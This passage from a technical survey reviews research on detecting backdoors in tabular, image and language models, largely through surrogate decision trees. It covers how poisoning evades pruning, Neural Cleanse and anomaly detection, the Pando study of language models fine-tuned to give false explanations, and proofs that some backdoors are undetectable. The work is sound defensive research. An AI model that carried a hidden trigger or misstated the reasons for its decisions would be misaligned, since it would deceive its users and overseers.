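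Similar defences mostly failed on the neural network. Deleting the least active neurons did not weaken the backdoor, and deleting too many reduced ordinary accuracy. The team measured how closely each neuron's activity followed the trigger and found no clean division between backdoor neurons and normal ones. Most seemed to serve both purposes. Further training on clean data lowered the backdoor's success only slightly and took more effort than training a new network. Deleting part of the first layer before this extra training helped noticeably, mainly on CIC-IDS-2017, but the team suspected that this worked only because the trigger was so simple.

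Turning this into a direct test of surrogate trees would take little extra work. Researchers could fit trees to the clean and backdoored versions of each detector, with the trigger in 0%, 1% and 50% of the queries, and count how often the trigger appears in trees of each size. This would show how well the arithmetic above holds when dozens of real features are candidates for each split.

### Detection results for other tabular models

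In *Tabdoor*, Pleiter, Tajalli and colleagues (2023) searched TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, one feature at a time. For each feature, they substituted every plausible value into all the test inputs and recorded the classes the model predicted.

One of their data sets describes patches of forest and is used to predict the type of tree cover. The search worked when the trigger was the slope of the ground, which has little influence on the prediction. The results were much less clear when the trigger was elevation, which has a lot of influence. High elevations led to the attacker's class in the backdoored model, but they also led to a single class in the clean one. In the backdoored model, elevations near 500 sent every input to another class, which looked like a second backdoor but was not.

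Triggers with two features were harder to find, and changing only one of the features did not always activate the backdoor fully. On a set of loan records, setting one feature to a particular value sent over 90% of a clean model's predictions to the same class, so a search for the smallest effective change would probably have reported that value instead of the real trigger. Comparing the results with those of several clean reference models would remove many of these false alarms.

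Some triggers combined three ordinary values that never occurred together in the data. The unrealistic queries that TREPAN generates could help reveal these triggers. If each value appears in 10% of the rows and TREPAN draws the features separately, about one query in 1,000 will contain the combination. But a rule based on that combination might be only weak evidence of a backdoor. On a set of physics measurements called HIGGS, clean models already assigned nearly 90% of inputs with such a combination to the attacker's class, so the same rule could appear in a clean model's surrogate tree.

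#### Newer attacks and weaker defences

Pleiter and colleagues had the most success with Spectral Signatures, which records the network's internal activity for each training row, finds the direction in which this activity varies most, and flags rows that lie far along it. Poisoned rows were usually clearly separated from clean ones, except with the three-value trigger on HIGGS. The method requires the training data, so someone who has only the finished model can't use it.

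Two years later, Tajalli, Koffas and Picek (2025), in *CatBack*, got far worse results against a backdoor that can alter every feature in a row. They tested four types of model on five main data sets. The table compares the two studies. Fine-pruning means deleting little-used neurons and then retraining the network on clean data. Both studies' fine-pruning figures come from the same type of network (FT-Transformer) and the same forest data.

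| Defence | Pleiter and colleagues | Tajalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Searching for the trigger | Could find a one-feature trigger in an unimportant feature | Neural Cleanse found no backdoors |
| Spectral Signatures | Separated most poisoned rows | Failed in over 75% of cases |
| Attack success after fine-pruning | 4.2% | 98.7% |

Neural Cleanse gives each model an anomaly score and treats a score above 2 as a sign of a backdoor. Most backdoored models and most clean models scored about 0.67. The highest score Tajalli and colleagues list, 1.91, belonged to a clean model.

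General methods for finding unusual rows did no better. On the ACI data set, with 520 poisoned rows among about 26,000, Isolation Forest flagged 520 rows, all of them clean. DBSCAN, which looks for rows outside dense clusters, flagged 18% of the poisoned rows and 56% of the clean ones. Google's Vertex AI service also trained models on poisoned tables without giving any warning, and the backdoor worked at least about 97% of the time.

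A surrogate tree would also struggle with this kind of trigger. The attack shifts values by set amounts from their original levels, so triggered rows do not share one fixed set of values, and a tree's thresholds can't test whether someone has changed a feature's value.

#### Results from TrojAI

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) reports on TrojAI, a US intelligence research programme that held competitions in telling backdoored models from clean ones. Several rounds used malware detectors. In a round on PDF files, the detectors used 135 features, and each trigger fixed the values of 3 to 30 of them. Even the shortest triggers would be hard to find by trying combinations, since there are about 401,000 ways to choose three features from 135. For a round on Android apps, the best existing detection method the organisers tried had an AUROC of 0.87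 overall but 0.62 against the hardest attack.

The competing teams mostly used either weight analysis, which looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights, or trigger inversion, which searches for a trigger, as Neural Cleanse does. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably more successful, especially for large models. It could also work well with surrogate trees. An analyst who recovered a possible trigger could put it in half the queries, and the tree would show which class the trigger forces and whether its effect depends on other features.

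The TrojAI programme also found detection much easier when the suspect models were adapted from one known source model, because the teams could examine what had changed. This is encouraging for the comparisons with reference models described earlier, although the teams compared weights, not trees.

### Poison supplied at prediction time

An attacker can also plant a backdoor in the context of a tabular foundation model, which is the set of labelled rows that TabPFN or TabICL takes as input with each new row. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) demonstrated this in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* on two collections of network traffic, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. With 10 poisoned rows in a context of 2,000, the models classified between 95.9% and 100% of attacks containing the trigger as harmless. On CIC-IDS2017, accuracy on ordinary traffic was above 99.8% even when a fifth of the context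 was poisoned.

XGBoost, a program for boosted trees, never responded to the trigger in these tests. But Nassiri and colleagues had trained it on clean rows, so this does not show that it resists backdoors. Pleiter and colleagues had already backdoored XGBoost by poisoning its training data.

Before the attacks, Nassiri and colleagues screened the data for shortcuts by removing every feature that could predict the labels with over 97% accuracy using one threshold. This is the same as fitting a one-split tree to each feature. The screen removed seven features from CIC-IDS2017 and one from N-BaIoT. It would not find their backdoor, because a split on the trigger separates only 10 of the 2,000 rows and the two classes were equally common, so its accuracy would be close to 50%.

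An analyst fitting a surrogate to a tabular foundation model has to treat the context as part of the black-box model, since changing the context can change the answers. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* points out that someone can delete a poisoned row after it has affected a prediction. A surrogate tree fitted after the deletion would describe a clean model. The paper recommends making each prediction traceable, and a saved copy of the context would let an analyst reconstruct the model that gave the suspicious answer.

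With these models, the analyst can also get a reference model without retraining, by replacing the context. They could run the same queries with the saved context and with one they trust, then fit trees to both sets of answers. The queries should include the saved rows, since any poisoned ones may carry the trigger. If only 10 rows are poisoned, as in Nassiri and colleagues' smallest attack, the analyst would have to allow leaves of 10 rows or fewer, or add copies of rare-looking rows with their other features changed.

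## Trees built on a network's internal features, for images and text

A person can read a split on income or packet size because those features have names and fixed meanings. An image's raw features are its pixels, and a split on a single pixel rarely means anything because the same pixel may show part of a dog in one photograph and sky in the next. Such a split can be meaningful when a trigger always occupies the same corner, because the trigger changes the same few pixels every time.

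Splitting on single words causes similar problems. "Good" suggests a positive film review unless "not" comes before it. Reese and colleagues also describe backdoors in language models that respond to a topic, such as computer science, rather than a particular phrase. A tree that splits on words would need a branch for each of the many words that can signal the topic.

One remedy is to split on a network's activations, the numbers its neurons output for a given input. Later layers combine many pixels or words into more general features, so a few splits on activations can replace thousands of splits on raw pixels or words.

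Activations can also separate inputs that get the same answer for different reasons. In a backdoored network, an ordinary 7 and a 3 with the trigger may both be classified as "7", so a surrogate tree fitted to the outputs learns the same label for both. *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering* (2018) examined activations in the last hidden layer. In poisoned sets of digits, road signs and film reviews, the inputs assigned to the attacker's class split into two clusters, one of them made up of triggered inputs. Positive film reviews, which the attack did not target, did not split this way.

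The analyst needs access to the network's internals to use activations, and a query-only service does not give it. The analyst must also interpret the splits, since "neuron 75 is above 3.2" does not describe anything a person would recognise, and still needs queries that contain the trigger.

### Imitating the last part of an image network

In *Sparse Oblique Decision Trees*, Hada, Carreira-Perpiñán and Zharmagambetov (2024) used a tree to imitate only the last layers of VGG16, an image network, on photographs from 16 classes. The network's early layers turn each photograph into 8,192 feature values, and its last layers turn those values into a class. The tree replaced the last layers and took the same values as its input.

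Hada and colleagues argue that ordinary trees are too inaccurate for this task unless they grow too large to read. Each node of their tree tests a weighted sum instead of a single value:

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … ≥ 0

Here the z's are feature values and the w's are weights, most of which the learning algorithm sets to zero. They describe two such trees.

| | Nodes | Features used | Error on test images |
|---|---|---|---|
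| VGG16 itself | – | 8,192 | 6.79% |
| Larger tree | 39 | 1,366 | 7.90% |
| Smaller tree, one leaf per class | 31 | 408 | 9.56% |

The error rates alone imply that the larger tree agreed with the network on at least 85% of test images, and a class-by-class comparison shows that it agreed on almost all of them.

The trees are small but still complex, since the smaller one has 15 splits that use an average of at least 27 unnamed features each. Hada and colleagues learned more from which classes the tree grouped together. Killer whales, bald eagles and coral reefs shared a branch with speedboats and container ships, while airliners and warplanes shared one with school buses and fire engines. Goldfish, which the training photographs showed in bowls, were far from the other sea life in the tree. The grouping seems to follow the background more than the object, so the network might misclassify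 an eagle standing on a road, though Hada and colleagues did not test this.

They checked the tree's account of the features by altering the features inside the network. Feature values are never negative, so zeroing every feature with a negative weight at a node sends all images down the same branch. They could make VGG16 itself assign nearly every image to a chosen class by repeating this along a path to that class. This changed only about 200 features. They present this as a new kind of attack, but it is also good evidence that the network relies on the features in the tree.

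The features left out of the tree may matter more for finding a backdoor. VGG16 made nearly the same predictions when it used only the tree's 1,366 features. Hada and colleagues suggest that the other 83% are either redundant or useful for only a few images. A backdoor could depend on these rarely useful features, which a sparse tree fitted to clean photographs would probably omit.

### Splitting on concepts

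The splits would be easier to read if each one tested a recognisable concept, such as "the third digit is a 5". Pan, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *SurroCBM*, tried to find such concepts automatically. They trained one network to compress images into six numbers and another to rebuild the images from those numbers. Small trees then used some of the six numbers to imitate several classifiers. The method still treats the classifiers as black boxes, because the concepts come from a separate network and only the classifiers' outputs are needed.

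A person still has to change each number and look at the rebuilt image to work out what that number means. In pictures of three handwritten digits, changing one of the numbers turned the last digit from 0 to 5 and then to 1, so Pan and colleagues took that number to represent the last digit.

The surrogate's size and accuracy depended heavily on the task. To imitate a classifier that checked whether the last two digits matched, it needed two concepts and an 8-node tree. Its accuracy was 88.2%, rising to 94.5% after further training on generated images. For a classifier that added the three digits, the tree had 27 nodes, and accuracy was 51.6% before the extra training and 73.2% after.

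A backdoor's trigger is also unlikely to become one of the concepts unless it appears in the images used to find them.

A tree's readability is hard to measure, even when its concepts are named. *ConceptTree* (2026) compared a tree for controlling a robot arm with a sparse linear model that used the same concepts. A few concepts dominated each decision in the tree, whereas the linear model added up evidence from many. But the comparison counted only the concepts on each decision's path through the tree, while it counted every concept with a non-zero weight anywhere in the linear model. That favours the tree, although people usually do read a tree by following a single path.

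### AntidoteRT: a tree of right and wrong answers

*AntidoteRT* (Usman, Sun and colleagues, 2022) fitted trees to activations to detect backdoors in image classifiers. (Antidote is a different program, which proves that poisoning could not have changed a tree's prediction.) AntidoteRT's tree learns to predict when the network is wrong, which depends on the true labels, so it is not a surrogate for the network. The method has six steps.

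1. Run the network on labelled test images, some of which contain the trigger, and record the activations in the last layer before the output.
2. Relabel each image with the class the network predicted and whether that was right, for example "7, correct" or "7, wrong".
3. Fit a decision tree that predicts these new labels from the activations. Each path to a leaf is a rule made of neuron thresholds.
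4. Find the "wrong" rule that covers the most images. Take its class as the attacker's target, and keep all the "wrong" rules for that class.
5. When the network is in use, flag any new image whose activations satisfy one of those rules.
6. To correct a flagged image, black out the pixels that mattered much more for images covered by the rule than for correctly classified ones, then run the network again.

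In one test, a white square in the corner of a road sign made the network classify the sign as "watch for children". The network misclassified all the signs with the square in the same way, so step 4 could identify the target class without anyone naming it in advance.

Usman and colleagues justify step 4 by noting that a poisoned network is usually accurate on clean images, so most of its errors should come from the trigger. This did not hold in all their tests. Their network for CIFAR-10, the set of small colour photographs, misclassified about 18% of clean images. That is nearly 900 ordinary errors in 5,000 clean images, while the trigger caused fewer than 50 errors in the smallest test. The method still caught most triggered images, probably because they produced similar activations and a single rule could cover many of them. Ordinary errors have many causes and would be spread over many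 rules.

#### Detection and correction

The table shows results on images that were not used to build the rules. Usman and colleagues set aside half of the triggered test images for this evaluation and built the rules with either 25% or 1% of the other half. For the handwritten digits, they used 1,250 or 50 triggered images alongside 5,000 clean ones.

| Images | Triggered images used | Triggered images detected | Triggered images classified correctly after repair | Clean images wrongly flagged |
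|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits (MNIST) | 25% | 86.5% | 85.8% | 0.9% |
| Digits (MNIST) | 1% | 54.2% | 31.0% | 0.6% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 25% | 83.1% | 62.3% | 1.7% |
| Photographs (CIFAR-10) | 1% | 75.8% | 47.8% | 1.5% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 25% | 95.4% | 93.5% | 0.5% |
| Road signs (GTSRB) | 1% | 91.8% | 70.6% | 0.3% |

With plenty of triggered examples, AntidoteRT usually did better than Neural Cleanse and STRIP, which need none. STRIP checks whether a prediction stays unusually stable when the image changes. Both methods missed every triggered road sign. But STRIP detected 89.1% of the triggered photographs, more than AntidoteRT did, and it matched AntidoteRT on digits when AntidoteRT had only 50 triggered examples.

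Even a low false-alarm rate can be a burden if triggers are rare. If 1 in 1,000 photographs contained the trigger, the rates in the third row would produce about 83 correct alerts and 1,700 false ones per 100,000 photographs.

A harder attack, DFST, gave photographs the colours of a sunset, so the trigger was not a fixed set of pixels. AntidoteRT still detected 88.3% of the altered photographs, compared with 6.1% for Neural Cleanse and none for STRIP. This is the best evidence here for splitting on activations, because a tree that splits on single pixels could not easily capture sunset colouring. The repair step failed, however. Blacking out pixels corrected the classification of under 5% of the photographs, and a second tree trained to predict the true class corrected only about 20%.

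#### What the analyst must already have

AntidoteRT's main limitation is that it needs triggered images with known true labels. Usman and colleagues have in mind a tester who notices odd errors and wants to trace and fix them, so the tester already has good reason to suspect the network. Someone with only clean images could run all six steps, but the rules would describe ordinary mistakes.

The method would also produce a "target class" for a clean network, since any network that makes mistakes is likely to have some "wrong" rule that covers more images than the others. The evaluation tested four networks, all poisoned, so it does not show how an analyst could tell a real target from a common confusion, such as dogs classified as cats. Running the same steps on a reference model would help distinguish the two.

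### Following active paths through a network

A more recent method finds triggered inputs without anyone labelling them. Høyheim, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Eliminating Neural Network Backdoors Through Active Paths*, tested it on a small network that classifies network traffic as benign or malicious from 121 features. An active path is a chain of connections from a feature to the output that passes only through neurons switched on for a given input.

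For a single input, the active paths add up to a simple weighted sum of the features, as in the exact conversion of a network into a tree. The contribution of feature j to the prediction for input i is therefore

φᵢⱼ = βᵢⱼ × xᵢⱼ

where x is the feature's value and β is its weight in that sum. Høyheim and colleagues calculated these contributions for every flow that the network had called benign and grouped flows with similar contributions. They treated the largest group as normal, then looked for the features whose average contribution differed most in the other groups.

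The researchers had planted the trigger in 1% of the data by setting a flow's highest time-to-live to 66, instead of the usual 62 to 64. The method found two main groups of flows, which differed most in highest time-to-live. All 3,233 flows in the smaller group had the value 66, compared with 3 of the 38,642 flows in the larger one.

To remove the backdoor without retraining the network, they set to zero the weights through which this feature commonly influenced predictions in the smaller group. In a second experiment, the trigger also set the lowest time-to-live to 61. The table shows the share of malicious flows that the network classified correctly.

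| Trigger | Before removal, no trigger | Before removal, with trigger | After removal, no trigger | After removal, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One feature | 91.34% | 5.19% | 90.91% | 90.91% |
| Two features | 90.91% | 0.00% | 90.91% | 90.48% |

Bachl and colleagues had largely failed to prune a similar backdoor out of a neural network. Høyheim and colleagues had an easier task in one respect, because they first identified the feature and then changed only its connections. Their test may also have included only a few hundred malicious flows, since all the percentages in the table match whole numbers out of 231.

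The method produces groups of inputs and a ranking of features, but an analyst could get rules with thresholds by fitting a tree to the groups. In the first experiment, a single split between 64 and 66 would separate the two groups with only 3 errors.

To use active paths, the analyst needs the network's weights and some data that contains the trigger. When the trigger used two features, each stood out less, so triggers spread over many features may be harder to find. Høyheim and colleagues warn that the method can't distinguish a backdoor from severe overfitting or a strong correlation in the data, so a specialist has to judge whether the feature should matter, just as with a suspicious split in a tree.

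### Trees in the TrojAI programme

TrojAI, the US intelligence programme on backdoors, used trees mainly to decide whether a model was poisoned. One team calculated statistics of each model's weights, such as their average and spread, and passed them to a random forest or boosted trees. These classifiers' AUROC ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 over seven rounds of the competition. The trees' features described the weights, so a correct classification did not reveal the trigger.

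Reese and colleagues also report an experiment that used trees to combine the verdicts of several detectors. One tree for image classifiers had two levels of questions. It called a model clean if one detector gave it a low probability of poisoning and another gave it a probability of at most 0.67. This was right for 130 of the 136 training models that met both conditions. Deeper trees overfitted, and random forests did better. A forest that used 5 of the 17 detectors performed almost exactly as well as one that used them all, and better than forests limited to a single team's detectors.

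These trees are readable, but they explain how to weigh the detectors' outputs rather than how a poisoned model behaves. The programme's leaderboard also uses "fidelity" differently, to mean how well a repair removes a backdoor while preserving the model's accuracy.

Bajcsy, Cardone and colleagues (2025) came closest within TrojAI to explaining poisoned models, though they did not use trees. In *Explaining poisoned AI models*, they measured how much of its capacity each network component used for images of a class. They expected a backdoor to act like a hidden extra class and increase the capacity used in some components. They compared clean and poisoned networks component by component, in groups of components and as a whole. This can show where in a network the poisoning had an effect, but a person still has to connect that location to a trigger.

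TrojAI's results also show why unusual internal behaviour is weak evidence of an attack. In nine of the first twelve rounds, between 4% and 14% of the clean models were wrongly flagged as poisoned by at least half of the teams' best detectors. The researchers suspected that some of these models had learned accidental shortcuts that work much like triggers.

### Pando: recovering a hidden rule from a language model

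For language models, the most relevant experiment planted decision trees and tested whether anyone could recover them. *Pando* (Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned 720 copies of a small language model, Gemma 2 2B, to make yes-or-no decisions by hidden rules. Each rule was a tree that used one to four of ten named fields. For instance, one rule about policy violations gave "yes" when oversight was low, logging was off and the estimated risk was above 70. Other models decided whether to buy a car or watch a film.

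A third of the models also learned to give the true reasons for their decisions, a third learned to give false reasons based on unrelated fields, and a third were not trained to explain their decisions.

An AI agent then saw ten inputs and the model's decision on each, worked out a rule and used it to predict the model's decisions on 90 more inputs. Some agents also received the model's own explanations or the output of one interpretability tool. The table shows the average share of correct predictions.

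| Information besides the ten examples | No explanation training | True explanations | False explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.0% | 73.0% | 75.0% |
| The model's own explanations | 76.4% | 81.8% | 73.1% |
| Gradients | 77.9% | 75.8% | 77.6% |
| Relevance patching (RelP) | 79.7% | 79.4% | 78.7% |
| Logit lens | 74.6% | 72.8% | 75.5% |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 74.9% | 72.0% | 74.9% |
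| Circuit tracing | 73.3% | 70.7% | 75.5% |

Most of these averages have a margin of error of about 2 points, so small differences mean little. Asking the model worked best when the explanations were true. When they were false or missing, only gradients and RelP, which estimate how strongly each field affects the decision, helped consistently. The logit lens translates a model's intermediate states into words, sparse autoencoders break activations into separate features, and circuit tracing follows influences through the network. None of these three reliably improved on the ten examples alone.

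To find out why, Zhong and colleagues checked what determined each tool's scores for the fields. Whether a field belonged to the hidden rule accounted for about 56% of the variation in RelP's scores but only 2% of the variation in the logit lens's scores, which depended far more on which field was being scored. The same problem could affect a tree built on activations. A neuron may respond to the word "logging" in every input even if logging has no effect on the decision, so finding a concept inside a model does not show that the model uses it.

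#### A plain tree search did almost as well

One method in the comparison searched for decision trees that fitted the ten examples and let them vote on each new input, without using a language model or the network's internals. It scored 77.1% for the models without explanation training and 78.5% for those with false explanations, where its score was close to RelP's. The method was built with the knowledge that the hidden rule was a tree, an advantage that someone investigating a real model would not have. Zhong and colleagues do not claim that their models store the rules as explicit trees.

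Deeper rules were much harder for every method. With RelP, accuracy fell from 96.6% for one-field rules to 60.8% for four-field rules. Identifying the right fields was easier than finding the exact thresholds and putting them together. Zhong and colleagues had an AI research agent spend about 25 hours trying to improve the results, but it gained only 1 or 2 points over RelP.

RelP's lead was largest, at about 10 points, with three examples and shrank as more were added. An analyst who can run thousands of queries may therefore gain little from such tools on rules this simple, and could instead fit an ordinary surrogate tree to the ten fields.

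*Pando* tests whether an agent can recover a rule, not whether it can detect poisoning. Every model had a hidden rule, so no agent had to decide whether one existed. Each rule also governed all of its model's decisions and divided the inputs fairly evenly, so even with four fields, each path through the tree applied to roughly one input in 16. A backdoor might affect one input in 1,000, in which case ten random examples would have only about a 1% chance of including an affected input.

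## Mathematical limits on detecting a backdoor

Some backdoors would evade any method that relies only on queries, whether or not it uses a tree. The trigger in the earlier example, which uses ten of 100 yes/no features, has far too many possible combinations to test.

An analyst who can also read the model's code and weights may not have to search this way, but how much this access helps depends on the task. Someone monitoring a model in use only has to decide whether the current input is a trigger. This can be much easier than inspecting the model to decide whether it contains a backdoor anywhere, because an attacker has to submit the trigger to activate the backdoor.

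### Inspecting a model

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, someone who trains a model for others can sometimes give it a backdoor that no feasible method can detect. This attacker controls the training itself, whereas one who can only poison the data has less power. The paper suggests that poisoning would probably not meet its strictest standard of undetectability.

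In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proved a related limit on poisoning. If the rule that defines the triggers reaches the model only through the labels of poisoned examples, the training procedure has learned the rule from those labels. A defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can learn the rule by running the same procedure. The attacker therefore cannot install a rule that is too hard for the defender to learn this way.

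Kaneko tested this on four language models, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. One rule depended on the number at a single secret position. With 10,000 triggered examples, the attacker's models distinguished triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. The other rule used a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, and neither side did better than guessing on it.

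This proof assumes the defender already has labelled triggers, which are hard to get in practice. Kaneko also tried collecting them with an existing trigger-search program. When the trigger consisted of up to eight pieces of text that all had to appear, the defender could still learn the rule, but usually needed more examples. With ten pieces, most runs failed to learn the rule within the limit of 10,000 examples.

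### How hard it can be to find a trigger

*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (Wurm, 2026) classifies the difficulty of finding triggers in ReLU networks, whose neurons are each either on or off. The analyst starts with a network, the pixels that the trigger may occupy, a finite list of values for each pixel, a range of possible images and a target class. The analyst must then decide whether some patch makes the network assign the target class to every image in that range that carries it.

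Computer scientists rank such questions in the polynomial hierarchy. Its first level contains questions that ask only "is there?" or only "does every?":

- "Is there an image in this range that the network assigns to class 3?" is in NP, because anyone can quickly check an example once they have it.
- "Does every image in this range get class 3?" is in co-NP, because anyone can quickly check a counterexample.

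The trigger question asks whether some patch works on every image. Combining "some patch" with "every image" puts the question on the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Even if someone supplied the right patch, confirming that it works on every image would still be a co-NP problem.

Wurm proved that the trigger question is complete for the second level, so it is as hard as any problem there. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. The patch sets some of the formula's variables, and the rest of the image sets the others. The patch forces the target class exactly when no setting of the other variables satisfies the formula. A program that always answered the trigger question quickly could therefore solve every second-level problem quickly, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

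This also limits what analysts can do with existing verification tools, which answer co-NP questions such as whether a model assigns the same class to every image near a given one. Unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, no method can answer every trigger question with a polynomial number of calls to such a tool. Analysts can still try every patch when there are few of them. Nine pixels allow 512 patches if each pixel is black or white, but about 4.7 × 10²¹ if each can be any of 256 shades of grey.

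The theorem concerns the worst case. It shows that some networks are hard to check, but not that attackers or ordinary training produce such networks. Wurm points out that even a complete problem can have easy instances, and detecting a conspicuous trigger in a small network may well be one.

The exact question also differs from what an investigator wants to know. The answer is "yes" for a clean network if some patch happens to force a class, and "no" for a backdoored network if the trigger fails on a single image in the range. Khan and Abusager's backdoors in linear models worked on about 99% of images, which is enough for an attacker but would not meet a definition that requires success on every image.

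Wurm's proof does not cover triggers whose pixels can take any real value, and the difficulty of that version of the problem is unknown. In the network built from a formula, a pixel value of ½ makes a variable neither true nor false, so a search over real values can find a "trigger" that no black-or-white patch could produce. Wurm suggests this may help explain why programs that search over continuous values sometimes reconstruct triggers that nobody planted.

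### What changes when the model is a tree

*Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) compares how hard it is to answer questions about decision trees and ReLU networks with yes/no features. Three of its results are relevant to triggers.

| Question | Decision tree | ReLU network |
|---|---|---|
| Do these feature values force the class, whatever the others are? | Fast (polynomial time) | co-NP-complete |
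| Can changing at most k features of this input change its class? | Fast | NP-complete |
| Can some set of at most k of this input's values force its class? | NP-complete | Complete for the second level |

An analyst can quickly check a suspected trigger in a tree, but finding the smallest set of values that forces the tree to predict a given class can still be slow if the tree is large. This hardly matters for a surrogate tree with 16 leaves, because a program can examine every path.

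Combining trees makes even the first question harder. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) shows that it stays manageable for a small fixed number of trees, but that the computation required probably grows steeply as trees are added. *Embedding and Extraction of Knowledge in Tree Ensemble Classifiers* (Huang et al., 2022) found a similar imbalance between attack and defence. Its method for planting a backdoor in an ensemble runs in polynomial time, while its method for extracting the backdoor has to solve an NP problem. A faster extraction method may exist, but the result suggests that a model built from trees is not necessarily easy to inspect.

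### A game about one suspicious input

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to describe the task of judging a single input. The players first agree on a class of functions that return yes or no, such as all decision trees with at most 64 leaves.

1. The attacker chooses an original function f from the class, and a distribution of inputs.
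2. A random draw from that distribution picks the trigger, x\*. The trigger here is a complete input, not a pattern added to one.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function f\* from the same class. It must disagree with f on the trigger, but can disagree with f on at most a fraction ε of inputs.
4. A coin toss decides whether the defender receives f with a random input, or f\* with the trigger.
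5. The defender has to work out which of these pairs they received.

The defender can read the whole function and run it on as many random inputs as they like, but never sees the other function for comparison. The attacker knows the defender's method in advance. A defender who simply guesses wins half the time.

The order of the first three steps matters. Suppose each function returns "yes" on exactly one input. An attacker who knew the trigger before choosing f could pick the function that returns "yes" only on the trigger, then create f\* by moving the "yes" to a random input. Whichever pair the defender received, they would almost always see a function with one "yes" and an unrelated input on which it returns "no". The defender could do no better than guess, even though these functions are extremely simple.

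The guarantees below assume that the trigger is drawn at random and that the attacker's method has to work for whichever trigger is drawn. This limits how they apply to poisoned data, because someone who poisons a training set usually chooses the trigger, and may choose one that ordinary inputs never contain, such as a white square in a corner.

### How rare the changes must be

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends on ε and on how flexible the class of functions is. Flexibility is usually measured by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the functions can label in every possible way. Functions that output "yes" above some threshold on one feature have a VC dimension of 1. They can give a single input either label, but given two inputs with different values, they can't label the lower one "yes" and the higher one "no". Trees with up to 64 leaves have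 a VC dimension of at least 64 if there are enough features, because a tree can put 64 inputs in separate leaves and give each leaf either label.

Christiano and colleagues proved that, for a class with VC dimension d, the best defender's chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(dε))

where Θ means "up to a constant factor". The chance of winning therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε shrinks faster than 1/d. Their proof gives usable constants. A defender can always win with probability at least 1 − 15dε, and an attacker can hold any defender to at most 1 − (d − 1)ε/2, except that neither figure falls below one half. For d = 100, this works out as follows.

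| Largest share of inputs changed | Defender can guarantee | Attacker can hold the defender to |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.85% | 99.995% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 98.5% | 99.95% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50% | 95.0% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% | 50.5% |

Rare changes favour the defender, which is the reverse of what happens when an analyst fits a surrogate. Functions in a limited class can't usually change their answer on one random input without changing it on others too. An attacker who may change very few inputs has to choose an odd function, and the defender can exploit the oddness:

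1. Draw a random sample of inputs, small enough that it will probably miss every input the backdoor changed. A sample of about 1/(5ε) inputs has at least an 80% chance of this.
2. Run the function on the sample, and use the results to predict its answer on the suspicious input.
3. Repeat this many times with new samples.
4. Reject the input if most of the predictions differ from the function's actual answer.

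This is close to fitting a surrogate, and it works because the imitation leaves out the backdoor. An analyst with a surrogate tree could similarly check whether the tree and the model disagree on a suspicious input. But the theorem relies on a learner that predicts the original function almost perfectly. A small tree with 95% fidelity would disagree with the model on 50 of every 1,000 ordinary inputs, and the analyst would have to treat each one as a possible trigger.

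### When computing time is limited

The prediction method behind the theorem takes exponential time. If a fast algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use that algorithm instead, and the whole defence runs in polynomial time.

No fast defence works for every class of functions. Christiano and colleagues proved that none works for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are networks of simple logic gates that can carry out any fast computation. Their proof makes two cryptographic assumptions: that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and that a program can scramble circuits so that nobody can feasibly tell apart the scrambled versions of two circuits that behave identically. Under these assumptions, an attacker can change a circuit's output on a single input, and no polynomial-time defender can detect the change noticeably better than by guessing.

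With unlimited time, the same defender would almost always win, because one changed input is a far smaller fraction of all inputs than 1 over the VC dimension of these circuits. The circuit contains the evidence, but nobody can extract it in a reasonable time. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce a model scrambled like this, although trained networks are hard to read even when nobody has scrambled them on purpose. They also suggest that a defender who knows how the model was made, including its training data, might succeed where one who has only the model fails.

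A defender may be able to disable a backdoor without finding it. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) proved that this is possible for some problems, depending on the pattern of the true labels. Such a repair protects users but does not show an investigator what the poisoning changed.

### A fast defence for deployed trees

Christiano and colleagues found a defence for decision trees that needs much less computation when the features are yes/no and every combination is equally likely. Let s be the largest number of leaves a tree in the class can have, and δ the error rate the defender will accept. The defence has three steps.

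1. Follow the suspicious input down the tree to its leaf.
2. Count the different features tested on the way. If there are k of them, a share 2⁻ᵏ of all inputs reaches that leaf.
3. Reject the input if 2⁻ᵏ is at most δ/s. Otherwise accept it.

For trees with up to 64 leaves and an error rate of 5%, the threshold δ/s is 1/1,280. The defender accepts an input that reaches a leaf testing 10 features, because that leaf receives 1 input in 1,024, but rejects one that reaches a leaf testing 11 features, which receives 1 in 2,048. Checking an input takes about as long as running the tree once and requires no other inputs.

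The defender rarely rejects a random input to a clean tree. The tree has at most s leaves, so the leaves that each receive a share of δ/s or less of inputs receive at most δ in total. In the example, the defender would wrongly reject at most 5% of inputs.

To see why it catches triggers, compare the leaf that the trigger reaches in the original tree with the one it reaches in the backdoored tree. The argument goes as follows:

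- The trigger is random, so with probability at least 1 − δ it reaches a leaf of the original tree that receives a share of more than δ/s.
- Every input that reaches both of these leaves gets different answers from the two trees. If the leaves test k and k\* features, these inputs make up at least 2⁻ᵏ × 2⁻ᵏ\* of the total.
- The trees can differ on at most ε of inputs, so 2⁻ᵏ × 2⁻ᵏ\* is at most ε.
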